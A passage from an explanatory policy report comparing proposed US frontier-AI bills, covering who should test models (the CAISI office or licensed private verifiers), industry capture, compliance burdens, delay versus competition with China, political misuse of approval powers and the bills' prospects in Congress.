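Supporters of private verifiers say verifiers can change their methods faster than Congress can change a law. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into the statute. It expected specialist firms to have more expertise and capacity than a government office, and it expected competition to give them a reason to improve. The Washington Examiner piece argued that CAISI cannot run the right tests because those tests don't exist yet.

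The missing tests are also a reason to start with the government. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that there is no private market in independent assurance yet either. It recommends that the government do the work at first and hand it over gradually if good private assessors appear. Khan noted that certified private assessors are most useful when a government has too many assessments to do itself, and there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff can also use classified knowledge about weapons more easily than private assessors can.

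Staffing matters more than funding here. Khan reads the June draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, the minimum that Sexton's memo for Third Way had recommended. Running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, but the people who know how to design them can earn far more at the companies. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

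The case for starting with government testing seems stronger, mainly because there are few developers and a private testing market would take years to build. That conclusion depends on CAISI, which was still a tiny office in November, getting the staff it needs.

### Capture, delay and political misuse

Large firms could capture any of these schemes by shaping the tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers and rely partly on figures they supply. Khan warned that a neutral law built on industry's benchmarks is in effect an industry regime, and that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI decides what counts as dangerous. The companies have most of the expertise, so excluding them would not work. Khan proposes that CAISI write the final version of the tests itself, publish its methods and have others validate them. Rules against officials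 moving straight between CAISI and the companies would also help.

Compliance costs are a smaller worry under most of the plans, because their revenue and spending thresholds exclude small firms. But Khan described the audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it entered the frontier tier. The FRONTIER Act reduces this burden by adding duties in steps.

Another objection is that any wait before release helps China catch up. OpenAI's answer was the statutory deadline. Amodei relied on export controls on advanced chips, which he credited with much of America's lead and asked Congress to tighten. A short review also looks unlikely to reduce that lead by much. On METR's trend, the frontier time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a month, and a developer can usually keep working on its next model while it waits. This argument is much weaker for the SAFE AI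 Act, which would test models before internal use and could limit the pace of development itself. Those limits would slow American research and would not apply to Chinese developers.

The suspension of Fable 5 made political misuse a more concrete danger. A president could use the MONITOR Act's approval power to hold up a company that had refused a military contract, and might never have to give the real reason. Amodei asked for safeguards against favouritism, and the FRONTIER Act's hearings, time limits and reports to Congress would make misuse easier to expose. But if these protections require the Secretary to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, a model that is only likely to cause one next year may stay on sale. A sensible law could set a lower standard for delaying a release than for withdrawing a model that customers already depend on, because a delay does less damage if the government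 is wrong.

Even the strictest plan is open to the opposite complaint, that it is too weak or too slow. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the frontier time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would be 32 times as long by the time the ordinary tests began. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators, but Congress could require companies to admit the first evaluators much sooner.

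### Prospects in Congress

The July FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three December bills with a sponsor from each party, was still a discussion draft on 4 December. Hashim and colleagues did not count the Senate draft or Anthropic's bill among the serious frontier bills then before Congress.

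The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The White House has meanwhile acted without a new law. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect put the administration's existing practice into law.
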